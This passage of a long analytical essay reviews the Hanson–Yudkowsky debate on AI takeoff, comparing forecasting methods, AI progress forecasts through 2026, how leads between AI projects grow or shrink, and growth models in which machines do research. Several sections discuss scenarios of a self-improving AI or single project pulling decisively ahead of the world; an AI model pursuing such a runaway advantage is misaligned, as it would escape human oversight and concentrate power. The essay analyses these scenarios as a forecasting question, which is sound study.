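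Yudkowsky answered that the hammer examples didn't support this use of history. In each one, a person examines the hammer itself and learns nothing new about it by grouping it with other objects. Even "volume and mass" only roughly summarizes what happens when someone tries to fit a thing into a tool kit. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume but would be very annoying to carry, and people know that shape matters because they can picture the packing.

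He objected more strongly to the reference class. He said that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Once someone agrees that AI belongs in the class, the forecast follows by arithmetic, so the dispute is about whether it belongs. Hanson said that he had tried to define the class by sudden speed-ups in growth, but similar speed-ups may have different causes.

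Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with the hemlock that killed Socrates. Someone could predict his death from the fact that hemlock had killed other people, or from knowing that a chemical in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles and that Socrates had the usual biochemistry. The two methods give the same prediction for Socrates, but they would give different predictions for a human-looking creature with different nerves. Only someone who knew how the poison worked would think to check the creature's nerves.

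Yudkowsky considered the beginning of life the clearest case of a past pattern breaking down. Nothing earlier in the universe resembled the first molecule that copied itself, so no one could have used a reference class to predict what followed. But its atoms behaved as atoms always had, and a good enough model of them would have shown where the copying could lead. Yudkowsky suspected that he himself might have expected the molecule to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop. The example supports his doubts about extrapolation, but it also suggests that causal reasoning is hardest when there is no precedent to guide it.

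Hanson's defense works better for the concepts of growth economics than for his growth series. The idea that discoveries get harder to make, for example, doesn't depend on who makes them, so an economist can replace human researchers with machines in an equation and work out what changes. Thousands of economists have tested such concepts, but not the hundredfold speed-ups in Hanson's series. He fitted those himself, and other researchers dispute whether they happened as distinct steps. Even the concepts, however, come from studying economies in which people did nearly all the thinking. Those economies differed in many other ways, but they all shared this feature, which a self-improving AI would change.

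### Shapira's bomb

In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), Liron Shapira asked what rule tells a forecaster when a trend applies. Suppose the United States accidentally drops a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York, and someone wants to know whether humanity will die out. A sensible forecaster would work out how much energy the bomb releases and how losing the region would affect the economy. Nobody would reject that analysis because past economic transitions took much longer than the minutes in which the bomb changes the economy. The growth series is obviously irrelevant here, but no stated rule excludes it. Shapira suspected that people work through the causes first, and then count the trend as evidence only if it roughly agrees with their conclusion. If they do, the trend adds very little.

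Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, also denied that errors in planning support the outside view in general. People are known to underestimate how long their projects will take, and they can correct for that bias by looking at how long past projects took. It doesn't follow that past cases can constrain a forecast when there is no known bias to correct.

The bomb example weakens some uses of the growth series more than others. Hanson could reply, as he did with the hammer, that different features matter for different purposes: the bomb's energy matters for whether people survive it, and past growth matters for how fast the economy will grow. But Hanson also relied on the series to claim that testers would have about a decade to catch dangerous behavior. The series tracks how long economies take to change and has no data on how long one AI system takes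 to go from harmless to dangerous.

Hanson replied in the comments, "You offer no other basis for estimating such rates." He added that Shapira had only appealed to uncertainty, and that the feared disaster also needed several other unlikely assumptions. His demand for another basis was reasonable, and other people could at least check his number. But an estimate isn't accurate just because it's the only one. If the evidence can't narrow down the rate, the forecast should be a wide range that includes outcomes much faster and much slower than Hanson's. Shapira's reply may be correct, but it still didn't estimate a rate. It said that simple designs for extremely capable planning programs exist, and that Shapira saw no reason why the path to the first one should be long.

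Yudkowsky's treatment of Moore's law suggests a partial rule that forecasters can extend a trend for as long as its causes stay roughly the same. This explains why he accepted a forecast to 2015 and rejected Kurzweil's. But forecasters have to know the causes to apply the rule. Historians still disagree about what produced the industrial revolution, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the same causes could produce another jump.

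### Hanson's two timelines

Hanson's forecasts show how much a prediction depends on its reference class. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded on 5 September 2019, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. This time he compared AI with earlier waves of excitement about AI. He recalled booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, when people pointed to impressive demonstrations, as they were doing again in 2019. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players, was a big step, but he thought similar steps had occurred in computing throughout the previous 70 years.

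His other main argument was that innovation mostly consists of many small advances. The most cited academic papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, and the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. This affects how likely an early surprise is. Suppose the average forecast for human-level AI is 200 years. If one breakthrough could produce it at any moment, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 2.5% over five years, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it needs thousands of small advances, it will take about 200 years, give or take perhaps 10%, and the chance of it arriving within five years is close to zero.

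Surveys in which AI researchers expected it within 40 or 50 years didn't persuade him. He recalled that researchers in one survey had given dates about twice as far off when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He trusted people with long and broad experience of AI more, and believed nearly all of them would say it wasn't close.

Hanson's 2019 forecast implies a date of 2119 or later. In 2008, the growth series had suggested to him that a new growth mode might be overdue or might arrive around 2075, and he thought machine intelligence was its most likely cause. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since he had always allowed that the series might fail or that something else might cause the next jump. But the outside view doesn't specify which comparison to use, and it gave him a date in this century when he compared AI with farming and industry, but a date in the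 next century or later when he compared it with earlier AI booms.

Hanson expected AI to take a century or more to replace most human workers because this boom looked like earlier ones, but that reason no longer holds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. None of the booms that Hanson listed produced anything similar. His forecast is still open, because AI has not replaced most human workers. In 2019 he suggested measuring progress by tracking the automation of American jobs, and Todd finds no large effects on employment or GDP so far.

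### Forecasts of AI progress since 2024

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen. The table below shows some of the largest misses. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, and the third row measures tasks by how long they take a human expert.

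| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
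| AI solves an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast is a particular problem for Hanson's advice to trust experienced researchers, because everyone surveyed had published at leading AI conferences, yet their forecast was wrong by nearly three decades. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027.

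Todd's explanation suggests that these results don't count against extrapolation. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would continue at the faster rate or return to the earlier average. Todd often guessed halfway between the two, but progress continued at the faster rate, so extending the most recent trend would have worked well. Predicting a return to the long-run average is also an outside view, so the forecasters had to choose which past period to use as their reference class, and many chose badly.

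Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had a similar experience. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the length of software task, measured in the same way, that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The best model then managed tasks of about five hours. Since 2019 the length had doubled a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. She raised her estimate to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reported that by 5 March a newer model had already reached about 12 hours and her forecast looked much too conservative. However, the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and if the true figure was near the bottom of that range, there had been hardly any progress.

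Forecasters who reasoned from causes made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes step by step how AI might automate AI research. The project's own review of the scenario's early predictions, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure the project later revised to about 75%. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months. Hanson would have expected people reasoning about an exciting new technology to err in this direction, but their error was smaller than many of those in the table.

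These results are weaker evidence about forecasting methods than the number of forecasts suggests. Benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue all rose because the same models got better, so the misses are closer to one surprise than to five. The forecasts also covered periods of a year or two, when people did most of the research. Yudkowsky accepted extrapolation under those conditions, and his own view of AI can't be scored because he declined to put numbers on it. The growth series hasn't been tested either, because no new growth mode has appeared.

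However, the causes of AI progress may now be changing. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, as METR tentatively estimated, then on a proportional scale AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and revised their forecasts within days. They had disagreed about when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Their earliest forecast had been an even chance of this happening before 2029. They all now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

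If METR is right, a trend fitted to the years when people did nearly all the research will understate the current pace, which is the problem Yudkowsky described with Moore's law. But his argument doesn't show how much further the pace will rise. To estimate that, Lifland and colleagues needed a detailed numerical model, which goes well beyond the weak inside view. They warned that working quickly might have introduced errors, and their new evidence comes from a single company.

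### Economists and technologists

Forecasts of economic growth have moved much less than forecasts of AI. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave it a 5% chance and the median AI expert 25%. The organizers had participants explain their reasoning to one another and rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarize the opposing case to the other side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

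One writer who is skeptical of explosive growth thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. Weak evidence should leave people's beliefs roughly where they started, and those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI. This fits the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, in which each treated his own starting point as the default and expected the other to supply the evidence. Hanson wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky to show why a sudden, superpowerful AI was more likely than it seemed. Yudkowsky thought faster minds would so obviously speed up progress that he would be "downright indignant" if they didn't.

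The events of 2025 and 2026 don't show which of the two camps is right. AI improved faster than the superforecasters expected, but it has had little effect on GDP so far, as most forecasters expected. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published growth scenarios run from a "modest" 2.4% a year to an "extreme" 15.4%. Even at the extreme rate, output would double only about every five years, whereas Hanson expected it to double every few months or faster.

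The same article also compares AI to broadband internet, which added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, and likens the extreme scenario to China's quarter-century rise from poverty to advanced technology. A forecaster could defend either as a reference class for AI, but they lead to very different conclusions. The article also objects that most studies estimate how much AI could raise productivity, while few examine what people would want the extra output for. This is the kind of causal reasoning Yudkowsky favored, applied to demand instead of engineering, and it points toward slower growth.

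Forecasters who were right about AI's abilities may be less reliable on other subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that they earned their reputations largely by taking steadily rising graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast from 2021, correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, and came close on the computing power of the largest training run in 2024. Most of its technical predictions held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. A good record on benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict what companies, courts and governments will do with powerful AI.

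## How inventions spread, and whether one AI project could pull ahead

Whether AI will progress rapidly is a separate question from whether one project will capture most of that progress. Hanson put the odds of one project suddenly doing so at under 1%, and he attributed odds of over 10% to Yudkowsky. The gap comes largely from a disagreement about how long an inventor can keep an advantage before other people copy the invention.

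### Engelbart and the self-improving tool company

At UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, engineers would use tool A to improve tool B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. When such a cycle is short and each tool helps a lot with the next, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. Hanson thought these bursts usually run out soon (Hanson and Yudkowsky). He counted at most three in human history that had noticeably changed the world economy's growth rate.

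The closest real case he knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including designing computer tools. He then led a skilled team that pursued the plan for years. In 1968 he demonstrated a computer mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Few teams have had such a head start on such a useful technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and other people turned his ideas into products.

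Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen modern software. He wrote that small teams have sometimes gained great power suddenly, but he couldn't recall one that had done it by using tools to improve tools.

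Yudkowsky's first reaction to the comparison was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" After reading part of Engelbart's proposal he took it more seriously, and he gave two reasons why the team had not pulled ahead. One was that its tools didn't help with the hard part of the work. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Most of the effort goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments, which the brain still has to do.

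His other reason was that a small team gets most of its technology from outside. If a team produces 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% better at producing it speeds up the team's overall progress by only 0.5%. Such a team gains more by selling its tools than by keeping them to itself.

This explains Engelbart's case well. It also implies that, to do better, an AI project would have to do most of the relevant research itself, and its improvements would have to make it better at that research. A company that still buys its chips and electricity from others only partly meets this condition.

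### Why inventions leak

In a 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the world economy's doubling time has been fairly steady because single innovations are usually tiny compared with the whole economy. To overtake everyone else, one small venture would need a far more powerful innovation than usual and would have to keep rivals from using it during its explosive growth. Its AI would also have to be much smarter in nearly all important areas, manage its own enormous internal coordination problems, and act on plans of its own. Hanson treats these as separate demands that make the scenario less likely, but they are not independent. An AI that was much smarter in nearly every area would probably also be better at coordination and at keeping secrets.

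In 2008 Hanson listed the conditions that affect how far a winner gets ahead. Leads tend to be larger when one win helps a competitor to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They tend to be smaller when firms buy inputs from one another, share technical standards, or can learn about one another's work. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added several of his own, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further.

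Hanson saw a trend toward smaller leads. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. In the 2023 post he added that large parts of the world had grown together in past transitions, "not one tiny part suddenly exterminating all the rest". This is good evidence against a takeover by a single team. It is weaker evidence that the gains will reach everybody, because Hanson described farmers as displacing hunters.

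Hanson made a similar point in 2010 by parodying the idea that a self-improving AI could take over the world. Land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how people had organized the city. He imagined geniuses who found a mathematical theory of cities, used it to build a far better city, and spent the profits on still better theories until they could conquer the world. Hanson argued that nobody worries about this because a good city depends on getting a great many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds. The comparison leaves out how much easier software is to change than a city, since a developer can alter a copy of an AI, test it and discard it.

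The size of the leading team's advantage also matters for plans to make AI safe. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had argued for slowing AI development until researchers knew how to give an AI stable and desirable goals. In a reply reprinted in a forum post as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson pointed out that this requires either every team to agree to use good values, or the first successful team to use them and then stop all the others. He doubted that the plan was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would need. If leads are small, the first team probably can't stop the rest, so the plan would depend on every team agreeing.

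### Replicators and human brains

Yudkowsky's historical examples are cases in which an advantage did not spread to others. The oldest is the first molecule that copied itself. Its copying errors mattered more than the number of copies, because some errors produced molecules that copied themselves better. Those versions spread and produced further errors, which began a search for better designs when no other such process existed. Nothing around the first molecule could imitate it or trade with it, and everything alive today descends from it.

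Yudkowsky's more recent example is the human brain, which is about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size. Human knowledge accumulated without chimpanzees, although by his figure they share 95% of their genetic material with us. He imagined a skeptic, watching early humans, who predicts that chimpanzees will be 95% as good at exchanging ideas and will share in whatever humans achieve. The skeptic cites comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. But explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than anything it could offer in return would justify.

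Hanson replied that genes hardly ever cross between species, so an improvement in human brains could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, inventions also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far the first users got ahead. He asked Yudkowsky what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching other AIs in the same way.

The reply accounts for both precedents and makes the dispute more specific. Hanson also questioned how big a step the human brain was. In 2019 he told AI Impacts, a research group, that work on human uniqueness points to several modest brain improvements that made language and culture possible. He said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his mind.

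Yudkowsky answered that AIs would have trouble sharing what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own internal concepts, so their thoughts are in effect in different languages. Sharing would be harder still between AIs with different designs. In 2008 programmers could reuse one another's raw data, but they rarely reused what someone else's system had learned. Sharing with people would be even harder, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

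Hanson expected the barriers between AIs to fall. New technologies start out in many incompatible forms, he wrote, and then converge on a few standard designs that make sharing easier. He also thought AI would need a vast amount of accumulated human knowledge, and that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

Since then, AI designs have converged much as Hanson predicted. The leading language models are mostly variants of one design, the transformer, and developers can pass on some of what one model has learned by training another on its answers. The models also contain an enormous amount of human knowledge, as he expected, but they get it by applying a general learning method to huge quantities of text, which is closer to the approach he dismissed. Yudkowsky's point about people still holds, because human brains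 cannot copy improvements the way AI developers can.

### How feedback turns a small lead into a large one

Yudkowsky explained feedback using the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is 0.9994, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor, k reached 1.0006, and the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes.

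In a self-improving system, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is ½, one improvement eventually becomes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 improvements, and progress stops. If k stays above 1, progress keeps accelerating. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools were well below this threshold. So was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise its own problem-solving rules. It improved some of them and then got stuck. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall like this or to explode, because steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

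Fermi could calculate k in advance, but Yudkowsky could not calculate it for an AI, and he called the analogy inexact. Each improvement to an AI has to be new, and the next may be harder to find. Crossing the threshold also doesn't by itself put one project ahead, since several might cross it within weeks of one another.

If two projects grow at the same constant rate, the leader's percentage lead doesn't change. Suppose project A starts with a capability of 1.05 and project B with 1, and both grow at 50% a year, compounded continuously. A stays 5% ahead, which keeps B about five weeks behind.

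Now suppose that a more capable project also improves faster:

growth rate = 50% a year × capability

capability after t years = c ÷ (1 − 0.5·c·t), where c is the starting capability

B starts out growing at 50% a year and A at 52.5%. After 1.9 years A has reached 420 and B only 20, so a 5% lead in capability has become a 21-fold one. (The formula gives infinite capability soon afterwards, so some physical limit would have to slow the growth before then.) But if nobody interfered, B would still reach 420 about five weeks after A, which is the same lead in calendar time that A had at the start. Whether that lead matters depends on what A can do in five weeks that B cannot undo.

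Finally, suppose that B also copies A's ideas, fast enough to halve the gap about every four months if nothing else changed. A's lead shrinks from 5% to about 1%, then widens to 41% by 1.9 years. It starts to widen when B's own growth rate passes 200% a year, the rate at which B copies.

| Assumption | A after 1.9 years | B after 1.9 years | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate falls in proportion as capability rises | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.6% |
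| Constant growth rate | 2.71 | 2.59 | 5% |
| Growth rate rises with capability | 420 | 20 | 2,000% |
| Growth rate rises with capability, and B copies A | 420 | 298 | 41% |

Copying keeps the leader's advantage small as long as it is faster than growth, which fits Hanson's account of farming and industry. If growth accelerates and copying doesn't, copying eventually becomes too slow to keep the leader from pulling ahead, as Yudkowsky feared. But AIs might also speed up copying by studying a rival's product and working out how to reproduce it. Hanson's history doesn't show whether growth or copying would speed up more.

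Yudkowsky gave the example of a race to run emulated human researchers on very fast computers. If the winning team has a one-day lead and its researchers think 10,000 times as fast as people, they get about 27 years of thinking done before anyone else starts. He used the example to argue that races become less stable as more of the research happens inside the competing systems, though he didn't expect events to go this way. Thinking time overstates the advantage when researchers have to wait for experiments or new equipment.

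### Sudden jumps in past technologies

A project could also pull ahead through one very large invention, without much feedback. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few big steps make up most of it, and he thinks innovation in general is not very lumpy. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for exceptions in 38 technological trends.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years of ordinary progress it skipped. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly broke with the earlier trend and wasn't just a product of patchy data.

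| | Jumps of more than 10 years | Jumps of more than 100 years | Robust jumps of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last column. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. On average, robust jumps of more than a century accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Most progress came in smaller steps, even though the researchers had chosen trends they thought likely to contain jumps.

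That choice means the study gives only a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Another count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about four (8%) would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, compared with 32% of the trends in the AI Impacts study. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) called the default chance of a large jump "quite low". It found the arguments for treating AI as an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

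The causes of sudden jumps in technology are more informative than the number of jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that airplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When they first could, in 1919, those years of gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once, and the crossing was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner's. AI could produce a similar jump if it improved steadily at many parts of a job but was of little use until it could do the last one.

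Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised the figure to around 4,500 times, because physicists had found a new source of energy and the United States had spent heavily on using it. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a comparably powerful insight about intelligence, and the bomb shows that such discoveries are possible, though rare.

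A jump on one measure may also bring little practical advantage. The *Great Eastern*, an English steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but ran at a loss for years. The transatlantic telegraph of the same year took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The telegraph failed after about a month.

AI progress in the study was smooth. The best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Neither did AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, although the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. These results support Hanson's view of ordinary AI research. They don't show what happens when AI does the research, because people did nearly all of it in those years.

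### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano also expects AI to transform the world quickly, but he thinks its economic effects will be visible well before extremely capable AI arrives. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that somebody will build a slightly worse AI first. People will use that one too, so the extremely capable AI will arrive in a world that weaker AIs have already made much richer and better equipped. Its owner would have a smaller advantage over that world than over today's.

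Christiano proposed counting a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the current rate, so even his "slow" takeoff would mean faster growth in world output than any in history.

Christiano also responded to the example of human brains by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so their failure to do so tells us little about how hard that ability is to improve. AI developers, by contrast, aim for useful skills and can sell each partial success. This makes human brains a weaker precedent, but an AI could still save little labor until it is good enough that people no longer have to check everything it does.

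Christiano's test measures speed better than it measures concentration. In the example of projects A and B, when growth rises with capability, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A world economy on the same curve would double in eight years, then four, then two, then one. It would pass the test, yet without copying, the leading project could still end up far ahead. Conversely, in Hanson's 2008 illustration, output is doubling annually three years after the first clear departure from normal growth. That economy might fail the test even if thousands of firms shared the gains.

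### Leads between AI developers in 2026

The most striking AI results of 2026 came from more than one company. OpenAI produced the solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and METR measured the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. Todd put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of world output. Hanson would expect their share to still be this small, although revenue could lag well behind capability.

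Followers have also caught up quickly with models that the leaders made public. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That is far less time than Engelbart's rivals took to turn his demonstration into products, but if AI capability doubled every month, a three-month lag would mean an eightfold difference.

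Followers can move so fast partly because of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes training a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with the company's stronger models. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by extensive trial and error, it solved only 47%.

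Distillation therefore shortens leads but does not necessarily reverse them, and it works only if the follower can get the stronger model's answers. A developer can prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, but it then gives up the revenue from selling the model, and rivals can still learn from published research and from employees who change jobs. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart would have gained little by hoarding his tools because they barely sped up his own research. A company whose model does much of its research has a stronger reason to keep the model private.

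Public tests cannot measure how far ahead a model is if nobody outside the company can use it. METR needed internal data even to estimate Anthropic's pace of progress. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and its rivals have not, its lead grows each year by what used to be a year's progress. If its rivals have also doubled their pace, they may still be the same number of months behind.

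## Machines that do research: growth models and AI laboratories

To work out what might happen if machines did the thinking, economists can replace human workers with machines in a standard growth equation. Some versions give explosive growth and others give hardly any change. The difference comes mostly from the assumption about how far plentiful machine work can make up for a shortage of everything else.

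### Hanson's economy with machine workers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, began with an equation of this kind:

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. Each exponent is approximately the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%, so 1% more labor raises output by about 0.25%. Once machines can do any human job, L includes both machines and people, and investors keep buying more machines as long as this is profitable.

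Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, that the human population grows by 1.5%, and that computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 35% a year with continuous compounding. The steady growth rate is then:

- **Without machine workers:** (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%, so output doubles every 16 years.
- **With machine workers:** (1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%, so output doubles every 18 months.

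The top of the fraction rises fivefold because labor now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The bottom halves because investors can turn output into more workers, who produce more output. If computer prices stopped falling, growth with machine workers would be 1% ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%, which is no faster than before.

Hanson considered his numbers conservative. Raising the three powers by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months. If customers still want people to do some jobs, so that human labor keeps a power of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Wages fall along with computer prices, although people who own a constant share of the capital could still grow rich. Hanson admitted that such growth seemed too far from experience to believe. But he pointed out that his growth series at the time gave a median date of about 2025 for a move to doubling every year or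 two, which has not happened.

AI doesn't improve itself in this version of the model. Technology improves and computer prices fall at fixed rates whatever the machines do, and the tenfold speed-up comes from having more workers rather than better ones. Hanson also tried a version in which people get better at making things the more they produce. Lowering the exponent on human labor from 0.25 to 0.241, and adding the difference to the exponent on computers, cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth kept accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. This version is too sensitive to be credible, because computers have probably taken over at least that much human work already.

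### An equation for new ideas

To model self-improvement properly, an economist needs an equation for research itself. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divided research into many tasks, some for machines and some for people:

Ȧ = A^φ × F(B × K, C × S)

- A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes the economy, and Ȧ is the amount by which it grows in a year.
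- φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If it is above zero, past discoveries make research more productive. If it is below zero, they leave mostly harder problems behind.
- K is the capital that does the automated research tasks, such as computers and laboratory equipment.
- S is the number of human researchers.
- B and C adjust for the share of research tasks that machines can do. As that share rises, people have fewer tasks to cover, so C rises and each researcher achieves more.
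- F combines the work of machines and people. It is a CES function, the form that Hanson used to join his growth modes, and Aghion and colleagues focus on the case in which neither input can easily replace the other. Economists describe this as an elasticity of substitution below one.

As long as people do some of the tasks and machines are plentiful, the number of researchers ends up limiting progress. If φ is below 1, ideas then grow at a steady rate:

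growth of A = (growth of C + growth of S) ÷ (1 − φ)

With no new automation, C is constant and growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, C grows too, and growth is faster but still steady. A single wave of automation speeds up progress for a while, and then progress returns to its old rate, from a higher level.

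Growth can also accelerate without limit and still be finite on any given date. Suppose machines do every task in producing goods, and technology improves at a constant rate. Output is then A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the capital stock. Each improvement in technology raises the return on all future investment, so the growth rate rises every year.

Infinite growth within a finite time requires stronger assumptions. If machines do every research task, capital replaces people completely and the equation becomes Ȧ = K × A^φ. More ideas then produce more capital, which produces more ideas, and if φ is above zero, both become infinite at a definite date. To show how much depends on φ, Aghion and colleagues substitute ideas for capital, which simplifies the equation to Ȧ = A^(1+φ). The table applies this equation to a stock of ideas that starts at 1 and initially grows by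 5% a year.

| φ | Stock of ideas after 20 years | Growth rate after 20 years | Stock of ideas after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 10% | infinite |
| 0 | 2.7 | 5% | 7.4 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3% | 4.0 |

Full automation of research is therefore not enough for an explosion, though Good's argument assumes that it is. Much of the evidence suggests that innovation gets harder, which is consistent with a low φ. Aghion and colleagues give two possible reasons. Scientists may have to learn ever more before reaching the edge of a field, a problem that an AI able to absorb far more knowledge might avoid. Or the easy discoveries may run out, in which case a better researcher faces the same shrinking supply.

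An explosion can also happen before machines do everything, if the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. The condition is:

σ ÷ (1 − α) × β ÷ (1 − φ) > 1

Here α is the share of production tasks that machines do, β is their share of research tasks, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. If σ is 1 and machines do the same share of both kinds of task, growth explodes once that share exceeds a third when φ is 0.5, or three quarters when φ is −2 and ideas get much harder to find.

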